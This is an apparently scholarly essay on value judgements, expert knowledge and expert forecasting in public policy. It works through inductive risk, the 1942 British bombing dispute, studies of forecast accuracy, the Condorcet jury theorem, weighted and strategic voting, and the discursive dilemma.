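Suppose two advisers, Maya and Tom, study the same tests and both conclude that the probability of contamination is 0.3. Maya thinks a missed harm would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, while Tom thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad.

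| | Cost of false alarm | Cost of missed harm | Threshold | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Tom | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Maya advises a warning and Tom advises against one, although they agree about every fact. If they told the council only whether to treat the water as safe, the council might well think they had read the tests differently.

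At a given probability, whether a warning is right depends only on how bad a missed harm is relative to a false alarm. At a probability of 0.3, a warning is right if a missed harm is more than about 2.3 times as bad. Better evidence could end the advisers' disagreement. If new tests lowered the probability to 0.05, neither would issue a warning, and if they raised it to 0.6, both would.

### Judgements made in the laboratory

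Douglas extends the argument to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her examples come from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given different doses of dioxin. The study became central to how regulators set limits.

Toxicologists first have to choose a standard of statistical significance, which fixes how much more cancer the dosed rats must have than the others before the difference counts as an effect. With a stricter standard, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real harms. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when a chemical has no effect. Testing more animals would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a price of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats.

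Counting tumours also takes judgement. In 1978, 1980 and 1990, pathologists examined the same liver slides from female rats in a dioxin study and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven who examined them in 1990, at the paper industry's request, could not all agree and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that count. A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who classes them all as cancer. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the larger doses had visibly damaged the livers and most of the borderline growths were in the rats given those doses.

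Finally, scientists disagreed about whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. The study had 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in every hundred, a group of 50 would have half an extra case on average, too few to detect. The same rate in a million people would mean 10,000 extra cases. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

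Douglas thinks values should affect how much evidence is enough, but should not count as evidence themselves. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. She thinks values matter little when the evidence leaves almost no doubt, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the field. Her argument applies even to scientists who are unaware of making such choices. She says that most scientists take their significance level from the habits of their field or from a software package. A toxicologist who does this has still accepted a balance between false alarms and missed harms that somebody else chose.

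### Whether advisers could report only probabilities

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) disputed Rudner's assumption that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor to inoculate children. A scientist who either accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe will give one of them the wrong answer. Jeffrey proposed that she give both of them the probability and let them decide. Maya and Tom would then send the council the same report, giving the figure 0.3, and the council would have to judge how bad each mistake would be.

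Rudner had expected this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, so she must still decide whether her evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses is not her job, even when they are about probabilities. He seems right that being 30 per cent confident of something is different from accepting a theory about how confident to be. A gambler can offer odds on a horse without having any such theory. But an adviser who has to put a number in a report must stop checking it at some point, and she has reason to check for longer if a wrong number could kill people. Jeffrey counted Rudner's answer among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

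Later philosophers continued to defend value-free advice. Ernan McMullin argued in 1982 that the people who apply a theory should weigh the practical consequences of its being wrong, and that those consequences are irrelevant to theoretical science. Douglas replies that the people applying it often cannot weigh them. By the time regulators saw a number for the risk from dioxin, the pathologists had classified the borderline slides, and no one could tell from the number how they had classified them. Reporting those slides separately would have helped, but a long study involves many such choices, and a report that listed them all might be of little use to a minister.

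Advisers can also avoid some value judgements by giving a range. If Maya reports a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, a council whose threshold is 0.1 knows it should issue a warning, and one whose threshold is 0.5 knows it should not. But if her range runs from 0.05 to 0.4, the first council can't tell from the range whether to issue a warning. She could narrow the range by accepting a greater chance that the true figure lies outside it, but how much of a chance to accept again depends on how bad a mistake would be.

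Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but thinks his conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments. Her case rests partly on the form in which they have to report their results. For instance, if an agency's rules allow only green, amber or red for a flood risk, a forecaster who cannot decide between amber and red has to consider which mistake would be worse. The choice of advisers therefore matters. Holst (2023), in *Worries About Philosopher Experts*, points out that governments may choose experts for their technical knowledge, which gives them no special competence in moral questions, and then receive advice in which technical and moral judgements are hard to separate.

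Jeffrey's proposal therefore looks like good practice but not a complete solution. It works best when the decision-maker can use a probability and the adviser had to make few doubtful choices to reach it.

### How much an agreed end would have to contain

Berlin's defenders have a good reply to all these objections. Maya and Tom gave opposite advice because the town had not told them how bad each mistake would be. If it had said that a missed harm was nine times as bad as a false alarm, both would have advised a warning. The town could also have forbidden deception, said how much weight to give lost liberty, and said whether it mattered who built the playground. Until it does so, competent people with the same facts can still rank its options differently, so it has not fully agreed on its end. On this view, Berlin's conditional survives the objections, which show how much a society must settle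 before it meets the condition "where ends are agreed".

The reply seems correct, but it makes the conditional much less useful. Berlin compared technical questions with those doctors settle, and most people would say that a doctor and her patient agree on the goal. Weber noticed that doctors take two aims for granted, preserving life and reducing suffering, and that these conflict when a dying patient begs his doctor to let him die. A complete objective would have to specify how much pain another week of life is worth. Few patients could answer that while well, and one who did might change his mind once ill.

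Some gaps are easier to fill. A regulator could have told the pathologists in advance which way to lean on borderline slides, without looking at any. Dewey's objection is harder to meet with longer instructions, because people cannot list things they will only discover they care about when they see a plan. They can instead hand over the question in stages. The town's engineers would work out the details of each plan on their own and go back to the residents whenever a plan involved something the instructions had not mentioned. They would have to ask about the floating crossing, for example, but not about which paint would last longest on the road.

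## Testing whether the experts know the means

Even if the town has filled every gap in its instructions, so that one of the junction plans is the best, the engineers may still not know which one. Berlin assumed that experts would have the knowledge to settle technical questions.

### Friedman's charge that theorists assumed the knowledge

In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argued that Berlin, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and later theorists had assumed that technocrats have the knowledge they need, without examining whether they do. He asked whether expert rule would achieve the technocrats' own aim of relieving more suffering than they cause, whereas most of its critics object that it is undemocratic.

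According to Friedman, anyone who wants to solve a social problem must know how widespread it is, what causes it, whether a proposed remedy would work, and what the remedy would cost, as well as any unintended harm it would do. Most remedies are rules meant to change what people do. How people respond to a rule depends on how they interpret it, and people with different beliefs interpret it differently. Friedman called this *ideational heterogeneity*. If the town puts up a speed camera, one driver may slow down, while another decides that the council is after her money and takes a residential street instead. He denied that statisticians can average away such differences as random noise, because each driver's reaction follows from her beliefs.

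Friedman allowed that prediction may be possible, since people who went to similar schools and follow the same news share many ideas. He wanted social scientists to study, case by case, how alike a population's ideas are. He did not think ordinary voters know better than experts, arguing that many of them think the solutions are obvious and that only weak or corrupt politicians stand in the way. Experts are more likely to know that policies can backfire, but he thought they were prone to a "spiral of conviction", in which the more someone knows, the more easily she can explain away evidence against her theory.

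Contributors to a journal symposium on the book disagreed about how serious the difficulty is. Zeynep Pamuk objected that Friedman had not shown that differences in ideas cause more failures than familiar problems such as missing data and poor measurement. Robert Reamer thought that people who speak the same language share enough ideas for a sample of those people to be a fair guide to the rest. Lerner, in *Social Science and the Problem of Interpretation*, argued that Friedman may have understated the difficulty, since people differ in how they experience things as well as in what they believe.

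Pamuk's objection seems the most serious. An insurer can predict fairly well how many of its customers will crash next year without knowing what any of them thinks, but only while conditions stay much the same, and a new public policy changes the conditions. Friedman's argument is therefore probably strongest against forecasts of what people will do under a rule they have never lived with.

Friedman proposed relying less on such forecasts and giving people the money and options to leave a bad job or school, since each person can tell whether her own situation is bad. Jonathan Benson and Reamer replied that officials would still have to predict how people would respond to the taxes that paid for this. Friedman had already admitted this in the book, where he claimed only that people usually know more about their own circumstances than any official does.

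### Hayek on knowledge that nobody has in one place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek accepted something close to Berlin's conditional. If we have all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, he wrote, the problem that remains is "purely one of logic". But he denied that any society faces this problem, because nobody ever has all that information. It is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little, and some of what they think they know is wrong.

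Hayek granted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though he noted that somebody would first have to choose them. He was concerned with knowledge of particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. This knowledge is often out of date within days. Much of it is also lost when officials compile statistics, because they have to group together things that differ in quality or location. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on it.

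That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought that prices provide enough information. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and firms all over the world use less tin without knowing why it rose.

Part of this argument is about ends, since Hayek says that only individuals know how much their own ends matter to them. That part does not apply to the town, which has already agreed on its end, but the rest does. A bus driver may know that the low sun blinds everyone at one junction on winter afternoons, which is not in the accident records. The engineers can ask her, and conditions at a junction change slowly enough for them to do so. Local knowledge is a smaller obstacle for experts when the facts change slowly and the people who know them can put them into words.

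### The planners' reply

In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered an earlier version of Hayek's objection. Critics of socialism had said that a planning board could never solve the thousands of equations that describe an economy. Lange replied that it could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price whenever there was a shortage and lowering it whenever there was a surplus.

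Suppose that at a price of *p* buyers want 100 − 2*p* tonnes of tin and mines supply 3*p* tonnes. The board doesn't know these equations, but it can find the right price by trial and error. It starts at 10, where buyers want 80 tonnes but mines supply only 30, so it raises the price. At 30 buyers want only 40 tonnes and mines supply 90, so it lowers the price. At 20 both amounts are 60, and the board stops.

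About thirty years later Lange wrote that his task would now be much easier, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a pre-electronic computing device, and in some ways a poor one, since it is slow and prone to booms and slumps. He added that current prices are a bad guide to long-term investment because the investment changes what people want; nobody demanded television sets, for example, before there was a television industry. But Lange conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check computed forecasts for consumer goods against what happened in the shops.

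His earlier reply deals with Hayek's problem better than his later one because the board learns by trial and error from what buyers and mines do. To use the computer, the board needs the numbers 100, 2 and 3 before it starts, and Hayek argued that nobody has them. Even trial and error works only if conditions stay the same for long enough. If a new use for tin appears while the board is testing a price of 30, the price it settles on may already be wrong.

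Faster machines do not remove this difficulty unless they also gather the information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI could record local know-how that used to exist only in people's heads and help those at the centre process it. If so, they expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less freedom to decide. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, but also describe conditions that would still favour leaving decisions to people on the spot.

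### The 1942 dispute over bombing German houses

In the spring of 1942 the British government had to decide how much of its war effort to put into bombing Germany. The advisers all wanted to win the war, and they disagreed about whether bombing houses would help. (Whether it was right to bomb civilians is a further question, which better estimates could not have answered.)

The case for bombing came from Frederick Lindemann, a physicist and Winston Churchill's chief scientific adviser, who had recently become Lord Cherwell. In a paper dated 30 March he reasoned as follows:

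1. A new bomber would fly about 14 missions before it was lost and carry about 3 tons of bombs each time, or about 40 tons in all.
2. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs fell on built-up areas, that would be about 200,000 tons.
3. In German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British cities, each ton had made 100 to 200 people homeless. At that rate, 200,000 tons could make 20 to 40 million people homeless.
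4. Germany's 58 largest towns had 22 million inhabitants, so most of them would lose their homes.
5. People in Hull had shown signs of strain when only a tenth of the houses were destroyed. Ten times as much damage would break the Germans' spirit.

Henry Tizard, a chemist who had championed radar before the war, wrote to Lindemann on 15 April to question the figures. He expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and thought that at most a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets. Those two changes reduce 200,000 tons to 70,000, and the number of homeless to between 7 and 14 million. He also warned that the new navigation equipment would not be ready before 1943. A 1941 study of aerial photographs, which Lindemann himself had started, supported his doubts about accuracy. It found that fewer than a third of sorties had got within five miles of the target. Patrick Blackett, a physicist working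 for the navy, also thought Lindemann's estimate was far too high. According to the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, both men thought it was five or six times too high.

The last step was weaker still. It depended on how people would react to losing their homes, the kind of prediction Friedman distrusted. The scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman had been studying the raids on Hull and Birmingham and had answered Lindemann's questions for his paper. In their own report, completed nine days after his, they found some anxiety but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town.

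Lindemann replied to Tizard that he had made the calculations for the prime minister's benefit and not for statistical analysis. He added that the bombing would be catastrophic for Germany even if the numbers were off. The Cabinet then asked a High Court judge, John Singleton, to look into the dispute. He reported in May that he doubted Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of continuous, increasing bombing if Russia held out on land. The Cabinet chose the bombing campaign. Germany surrendered three years later, after Allied armies had invaded it from both sides.

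Snow told this story in lectures at Harvard in 1960. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reported him as saying that a postwar survey had found Lindemann's estimates ten times too high, and that the policy prevailed because Lindemann was in power. He also quoted Tizard as saying that Britain had spent more effort on bombing Germany than the damage was worth.

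Snow's account should be read with some caution. It drew many criticisms, especially of its treatment of the personal quarrel between Tizard and Lindemann, though The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961) praised its "brevity and balance". The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics* describes Snow's reply that the critics had missed his main point. But the order to bomb whole urban areas dates from 14 February, six weeks before Lindemann's paper. The paper therefore helped to save a policy that the air force already wanted, and Lindemann's friendship with Churchill cannot fully explain it.

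Whatever the right multiple is, distinguished scientists who shared an end had given estimates that differed several-fold. They could have settled some of their differences before the Cabinet had to decide, for example by checking how many bombs were landing near their targets. The effect of bombing on German morale was much harder to test in that time.

### How accurate experts have been

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of expert political forecasts, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. From the 1980s until 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average the experts did little better than someone who gave each outcome the same probability,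 and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts forecasting in their own speciality did better than a group of undergraduates but hardly any better than experts from other fields.

Tetlock explained the differences among experts using Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Experts who fitted everything into a single theory made worse forecasts than those who drew on several, particularly in long-range forecasts within their own field. This resembles Friedman's spiral of conviction. But the results do not show that experts know no more than other people. Tetlock avoided questions so easy that they would have annoyed his experts, and knowledge makes the most obvious difference on easy questions.

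In 2023 Igor Grossmann and colleagues reported on a tournament in which teams of social scientists predicted monthly changes in American society, including changes in life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of simple statistical models or ordinary members of the public. Teams did better when they had studied the subject they were predicting, used simpler models and relied on past data.

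In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), another Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries. When the officials said that a statement had a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 per cent of the time. Brief training made them noticeably less overconfident.

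Overconfidence can cancel out real knowledge. Researchers often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an official says "90 per cent" every time and is right 60 per cent of the time. Her average score is

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

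Somebody who knows nothing and always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25. If the official had said "60 per cent", she would have scored 0.24, so her knowledge would have given her a slight advantage.

Experts can also be too cautious about change. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, about long-term risks and nearer events. In 2025 it compared the early answers with what had happened and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two groups. Both underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. On four questions about it, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. Subject knowledge seems to have helped, though four questions on one fast-moving subject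 are not much evidence.

Experts can also disagree about what existing data show. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same records from professional football and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means that dark-skinned and light-skinned players had the same odds of a red card and 2 means that dark-skinned players had twice the odds. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

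The teams got different results mainly because they made different but defensible choices, such as whether to take a player's position into account. Their expertise and prior expectations explained little of the spread. If the football authorities had hired only one of these teams, they might have heard that there was no clear evidence of bias or that the odds were nearly three times as high. Still, no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the results together gave a fairly good idea of the answer.

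In *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, Reiss (2019) argues that no social-scientific knowledge is uncontroversial, so social scientists need to be kept in check, not given more power. That seems too strong if it means we should never rely on them, because people can dispute a well-supported finding. But the controversy is a good reason to ask for more than one analysis.

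### Where experts do well

Some experts are very accurate. When American weather forecasters say there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 per cent of those days. Chess masters can often find a strong move within seconds. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the debate about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a good chance to learn its regularities. Fast feedback helps experts learn them. A forecaster who is wrong about Tuesday's rain finds out the same day, and she makes hundreds of similar forecasts a year. An economist who predicts the effects of a pension reform may have to wait decades for the results, and many other things will have changed by then.

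The pandemic shows that fast feedback isn't enough without regularity. Health agencies learned within weeks whether their forecasts were right, but Christensen and colleagues note that some agencies were still badly wrong about demand for intensive care beds in the fourth or fifth wave. Advice also differed between similar countries. Sweden's experts recommended much softer measures than their Nordic counterparts in the first phase, and the Dutch health agency long doubted that face masks worked, partly because it thought people wearing them might keep less distance.

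Feedback can mislead people, too. Suppose a town has 100 equally dangerous junctions, each with an average of two accidents a year. By chance alone, about five of them will have five or more accidents in a given year. If the council rebuilds those five, accidents there will probably fall by more than half the next year, even if the rebuilding did nothing, because each junction still averages two a year. An engineer who watched this happen every year could become very confident in a useless design. She could avoid the mistake by choosing at random which of the junctions with many accidents to rebuild and comparing them with the ones left alone.

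So the town has good reason to trust its engineers about braking distances on wet asphalt, which they can test repeatedly, but less reason to trust them about how drivers will respond to a kind of junction nobody has built.

### How a layperson can tell which expert to trust

Residents who are not engineers still have to decide which engineers to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to decide. Singleton and the Cabinet could have used all five in 1942.

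A layperson can listen to the experts' arguments. She often cannot check their premises, but she may notice that one expert answers objections and the other avoids them. Tizard asked how many bombs would hit their targets, and Lindemann replied that his calculations weren't meant for statistical analysis. A layperson might well have held that reply against him. But this test can mislead, because some people are better at debating, and a quick answer can sound good to somebody who does not understand it.

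She can also see how many other experts agree, although numbers alone prove little. Suppose two engineers each get yes-or-no questions right 80 per cent of the time, and she starts with no idea of the answer. If one says yes, the chance that yes is correct is 80 per cent. If the other has studied the question independently and also says yes, it rises to 94 per cent. But if he always repeats what his colleague says, it stays at 80 per cent. A layperson may find it hard to tell whether experts agree because they have all looked at the evidence or because they had the same teacher. (What to do when they disagree depends partly on the rule for pooling their opinions.)

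Credentials are easier to check, but a layperson has to know which ones mean something. Christensen and colleagues point out that people outside a field will struggle to tell good journals and institutes from poor ones. Holst notes that people who rely on an expert community to rank its members must also work out which communities to trust. Astrologers, for example, could give each other diplomas. Credentials would not have helped in 1942, because eminent scientists were on both sides.

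Interests and biases are sometimes easier for outsiders to see. Air force leaders welcomed Lindemann's paper when critics wanted to give the air force's resources to the army and navy. But Blackett worked for the navy, which stood to gain if the bombing was cut back. Someone who has an interest in a conclusion may still be right about it, and if every expert has one, looking for interests may not help outsiders choose between them. Advisers who tell politicians what they want to hear are also hard to detect. Critics accused Boris Johnson's scientific advisers of this when they recommended delaying Britain's first lockdown in 2020.

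Goldman's last test is an expert's track record. A layperson who doesn't know how astronomers calculate eclipses can still look up on the predicted day and see whether they were right. This makes it possible to judge some experts without sharing their expertise. The test requires a reasonable number of past predictions that were clear enough to check and were about the same kind of question. Tizard had been right about radar, while Lindemann had favoured less successful devices, such as bombs dropped on aircraft from above. That was some reason to prefer Tizard's judgement about equipment, but little evidence of which of them understood German morale.

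Friedman doubted that laypeople could solve this problem. Kling's *Jeffrey Friedman on expertise in public policy* quotes his argument that non-experts cannot reliably judge between experts who disagree, or notice when all the experts are wrong. If anyone does have the expertise that a complex problem requires, he thought, "we are unlikely to know who has it". This seems too pessimistic about forecasts of weather or eclipses, where a layperson can count the successes. It is much more plausible for a single large decision such as the bombing campaign, where nobody had a record of similar predictions and the results would come too late.

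A council can test people's forecasts before it needs their advice. It could ask its engineers to record, for every junction they rebuild, how many accidents they expect over the next three years with and without the work. It could ask the bus drivers to do the same. After twenty or thirty junctions, residents who know nothing about engineering could check both sets of forecasts against the accident records, and compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule that predicts the average for similar junctions.

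## Combining the judgements of experts who disagree

Suppose the council has kept such records for years, and the engineers with the best records still disagree about which junction to rebuild. They all want as few expected deaths as possible, so the problem is how to pool their beliefs. Unless the junctions tie, some of the engineers are wrong about which one would save more lives, and each engineer's opinion is evidence that the others should take into account. If each engineer instead favoured the junction nearest his own house, their aims would conflict, and a vote among them would only decide whose interest won.

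If a society shares one objective, a council of experts can judge a rule for pooling their beliefs by how often it gives the right answer. But the best rule depends on how reliable each expert is, how much their information overlaps and which mistakes would be worse, and the experts may disagree about those things too.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first important result about this in 1785. He considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem has two assumptions:

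1. Every member has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
2. The members are right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them is right says nothing about whether another is.

If both hold, larger groups are more likely to choose correctly, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. (To avoid ties, the theorem compares groups with an odd number of members.)

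Suppose each engineer is right 60 per cent of the time. In a group of three, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 engineers the figure is 75.3 per cent, and with 101 it is 97.9 per cent. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the correct side 60 per cent of the time. After many tosses, the share that land correctly is very likely to be close to 60 per cent, and so above half.

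If each engineer is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, reason backwards from a voting result. If the theorem's model is correct and 60 per cent of a large electorate vote for a proposal, the voters must on average be right either about 60 or about 40 per cent of the time. The result fits both possibilities, so thinking that the majority is right requires other grounds.

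The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. A precise shared objective provides one. If the council had asked only for "safer roads", the engineers might not be voting on the same question, and it would be unclear which answer was correct.

### Giving better experts more weight

Equal votes can waste knowledge when some experts are better than others. Take a committee of one engineer who is right 90 per cent of the time and two who are right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right if the best engineer is right and at least one colleague agrees, or if she is wrong and both colleagues are right:

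0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792

The committee would do better to let her decide alone.

It would do at least as well to keep everyone and weight their votes. Suppose that both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at the start, that the experts err independently, and that each is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. If an expert with reliability *p* says yes, the odds of yes are multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). If she says no, divide by the same number. To combine several experts, multiply all these factors together. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the best rule adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total:

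weight = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

| Reliability *p* | *p*/(1 − *p*) | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |

Six people with a reliability of 60 per cent who all agree have a total weight of 2.43, so they outweigh one expert with a reliability of 90 per cent, whose weight is 2.20. The odds in their favour are 1.5⁶ to 9, or about 11.4 to 9, so they are right about 56 per cent of the time when she disagrees with them. Five such people have a total weight of only 2.03, so the group should believe the expert instead. Someone who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so her answering yes is evidence that the correct answer is no.

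The weights also help to decide whether to enlarge a committee in which everyone has one vote. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017), in *Are Two Better than One?*, show that adding two members improves such a committee if their combined weight is larger than that of any existing member. Two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time have the combined weight of one person who is right about 69 per cent of the time, so adding them would improve a committee of engineers who are each right 65 per cent of the time.

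These weights depend on how reliable each expert is, which the council can only estimate from track records. If the best engineer's true reliability is 80 per cent rather than 90, it takes four agreeing colleagues to outweigh her, not six. The engineers may well dispute the estimates, since whoever sets the weights can decide a close question. The council could avoid that dispute by giving everybody an equal vote, but it would then be choosing a rule for its fairness. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this a procedural justification and distinguish it from an epistemic one, which concerns how well the group's opinion reflects the evidence. People who share an objective may still disagree about how much accuracy to give up in order to treat every expert alike.

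### When experts make the same mistakes

Condorcet's assumption of independence rarely holds. A secret ballot stops engineers from copying each other's votes, but they may still have read the same reports, learned the same methods or worked from the same faulty data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes. Because of them, if one engineer is wrong, the others are usually more likely to be wrong too.

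Suppose all the engineers rely on one traffic model. On three questions out of four the model is a good guide, and each engineer is right 70 per cent of the time. On the remaining questions it is misleading, and each is right only 30 per cent of the time. Each engineer is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. We also assume that their errors are independent once we know whether the model is misleading.

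| Number of engineers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 71.1% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 75.0% |

Adding more engineers could not raise accuracy above 75 per cent, because the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong whenever the model is misleading. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a more general theorem. Under their assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable, but even a huge group will be wrong roughly as often as its members' shared evidence is misleading.

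In this example, adding 90 engineers to a group of 11 would raise its accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. The town would probably gain more from adding a few engineers who used a different model. Correlation also changes how much weight each person's judgement should get. If five of the six people who outweighed the expert had copied the sixth, the six together should get a weight of 0.41, against her 2.20.

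Discussion among experts gives each of them more evidence, but it also makes their evidence more alike, which reduces the benefit of taking a majority vote. The council could get some of both benefits by asking each engineer for a written opinion before the meeting and another after it.

### Voting against one's own opinion

So far the engineers have each voted for the option they believed was correct. The economists Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that this may not be rational, even when everyone wants the group to choose correctly. A vote affects the outcome only when the other votes are evenly split, so a voter should ask what she would believe if they were, since the split might itself be evidence about which option is correct.

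Suppose a flood wall is equally likely to be cracked or sound. Three engineers each test a different part and vote without talking to each other, and the majority decides whether to declare the wall cracked. The test never finds a crack in a sound wall, but it misses half the time when the wall is cracked. An engineer whose test finds nothing should lower her estimate of the chance of a crack from a half to a third. If she were deciding alone, she would call the wall sound.

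Suppose her two colleagues vote according to their tests. Her vote matters only if one of them votes "cracked" and the other "sound". In that case one of them has found a crack, so the wall is certainly cracked. She should therefore vote "cracked", even though her own test found nothing and she thinks the wall is probably sound.

If all three vote according to their tests, they catch a cracked wall half the time and never condemn a sound one, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. If one of them always votes "cracked", the group declares the wall cracked whenever either of the others finds a crack, and is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Honest voting is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only her own.

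In 1998 the economist Andrew McLennan showed that when voters share an aim, the combination of voting strategies that gives the group its best chance of being right is an equilibrium. If one member could do better by changing her strategy, the group would also do better, which is impossible because the combination is already the best. This combination is at least as good as honest voting, so where the jury theorem shows that honest voters would do well, rational voters with a common aim can do at least as well.

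McLennan's argument shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the engineers will find it. If two of them separately decide to vote "cracked" whatever their tests say, the group will condemn every wall and be right only half the time. They need to agree on who will vote that way. Or they could change the rule so that one vote is enough to declare the wall cracked. Each can then vote according to her test, and the group is right 93.75 per cent of the time. Talking before they vote would also work, since anyone who had found a crack could say so. Experts have no reason to hide evidence from each other if they share an aim, though they might if they only appear to share one.

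### A majority for each reason and against the conclusion

A group may also have to settle several connected questions at once. Suppose three engineers must advise a riverside town on whether to evacuate. They agree that the town should evacuate only if the water will reach the flood wall's limit *and* the wall will then fail.

| | Water will reach the limit | Wall will then fail | Evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
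| Ines | Yes | No | No |
| Omar | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer's judgements are consistent, but the majority judgements conflict because most engineers accept each reason for evacuating and most reject the evacuation. Lawyers first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, where majorities might find that a contract was valid and that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only a minority found him liable. Philosophers now call it the *discursive dilemma*.

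The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that replacing majority rule would not remove the problem. They looked for a rule that accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, treats all members alike and treats all propositions alike. They also wanted the group's own judgements to be consistent, to include whatever follows from them, and to accept either each proposition or its negation. No rule can do all of this. The table is enough to show why for three people:

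1. "The water will reach the limit" has two supporters, Ines and Ruth. "The wall will then fail" also has two, Omar and Ruth. So does "it is not the case that both are true", which Ines and Omar believe.
2. A rule that treats people and propositions alike must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three.
3. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself.
4. If it rejects them, the group has to accept their negations. It then believes that the water will not reach the limit, that the wall would not fail, and that both things will happen. This is a contradiction too.

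The result resembles Arrow's theorem about combining rankings, but it applies to judgements about connected facts. According to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), other theorists soon superseded it with stronger theorems.

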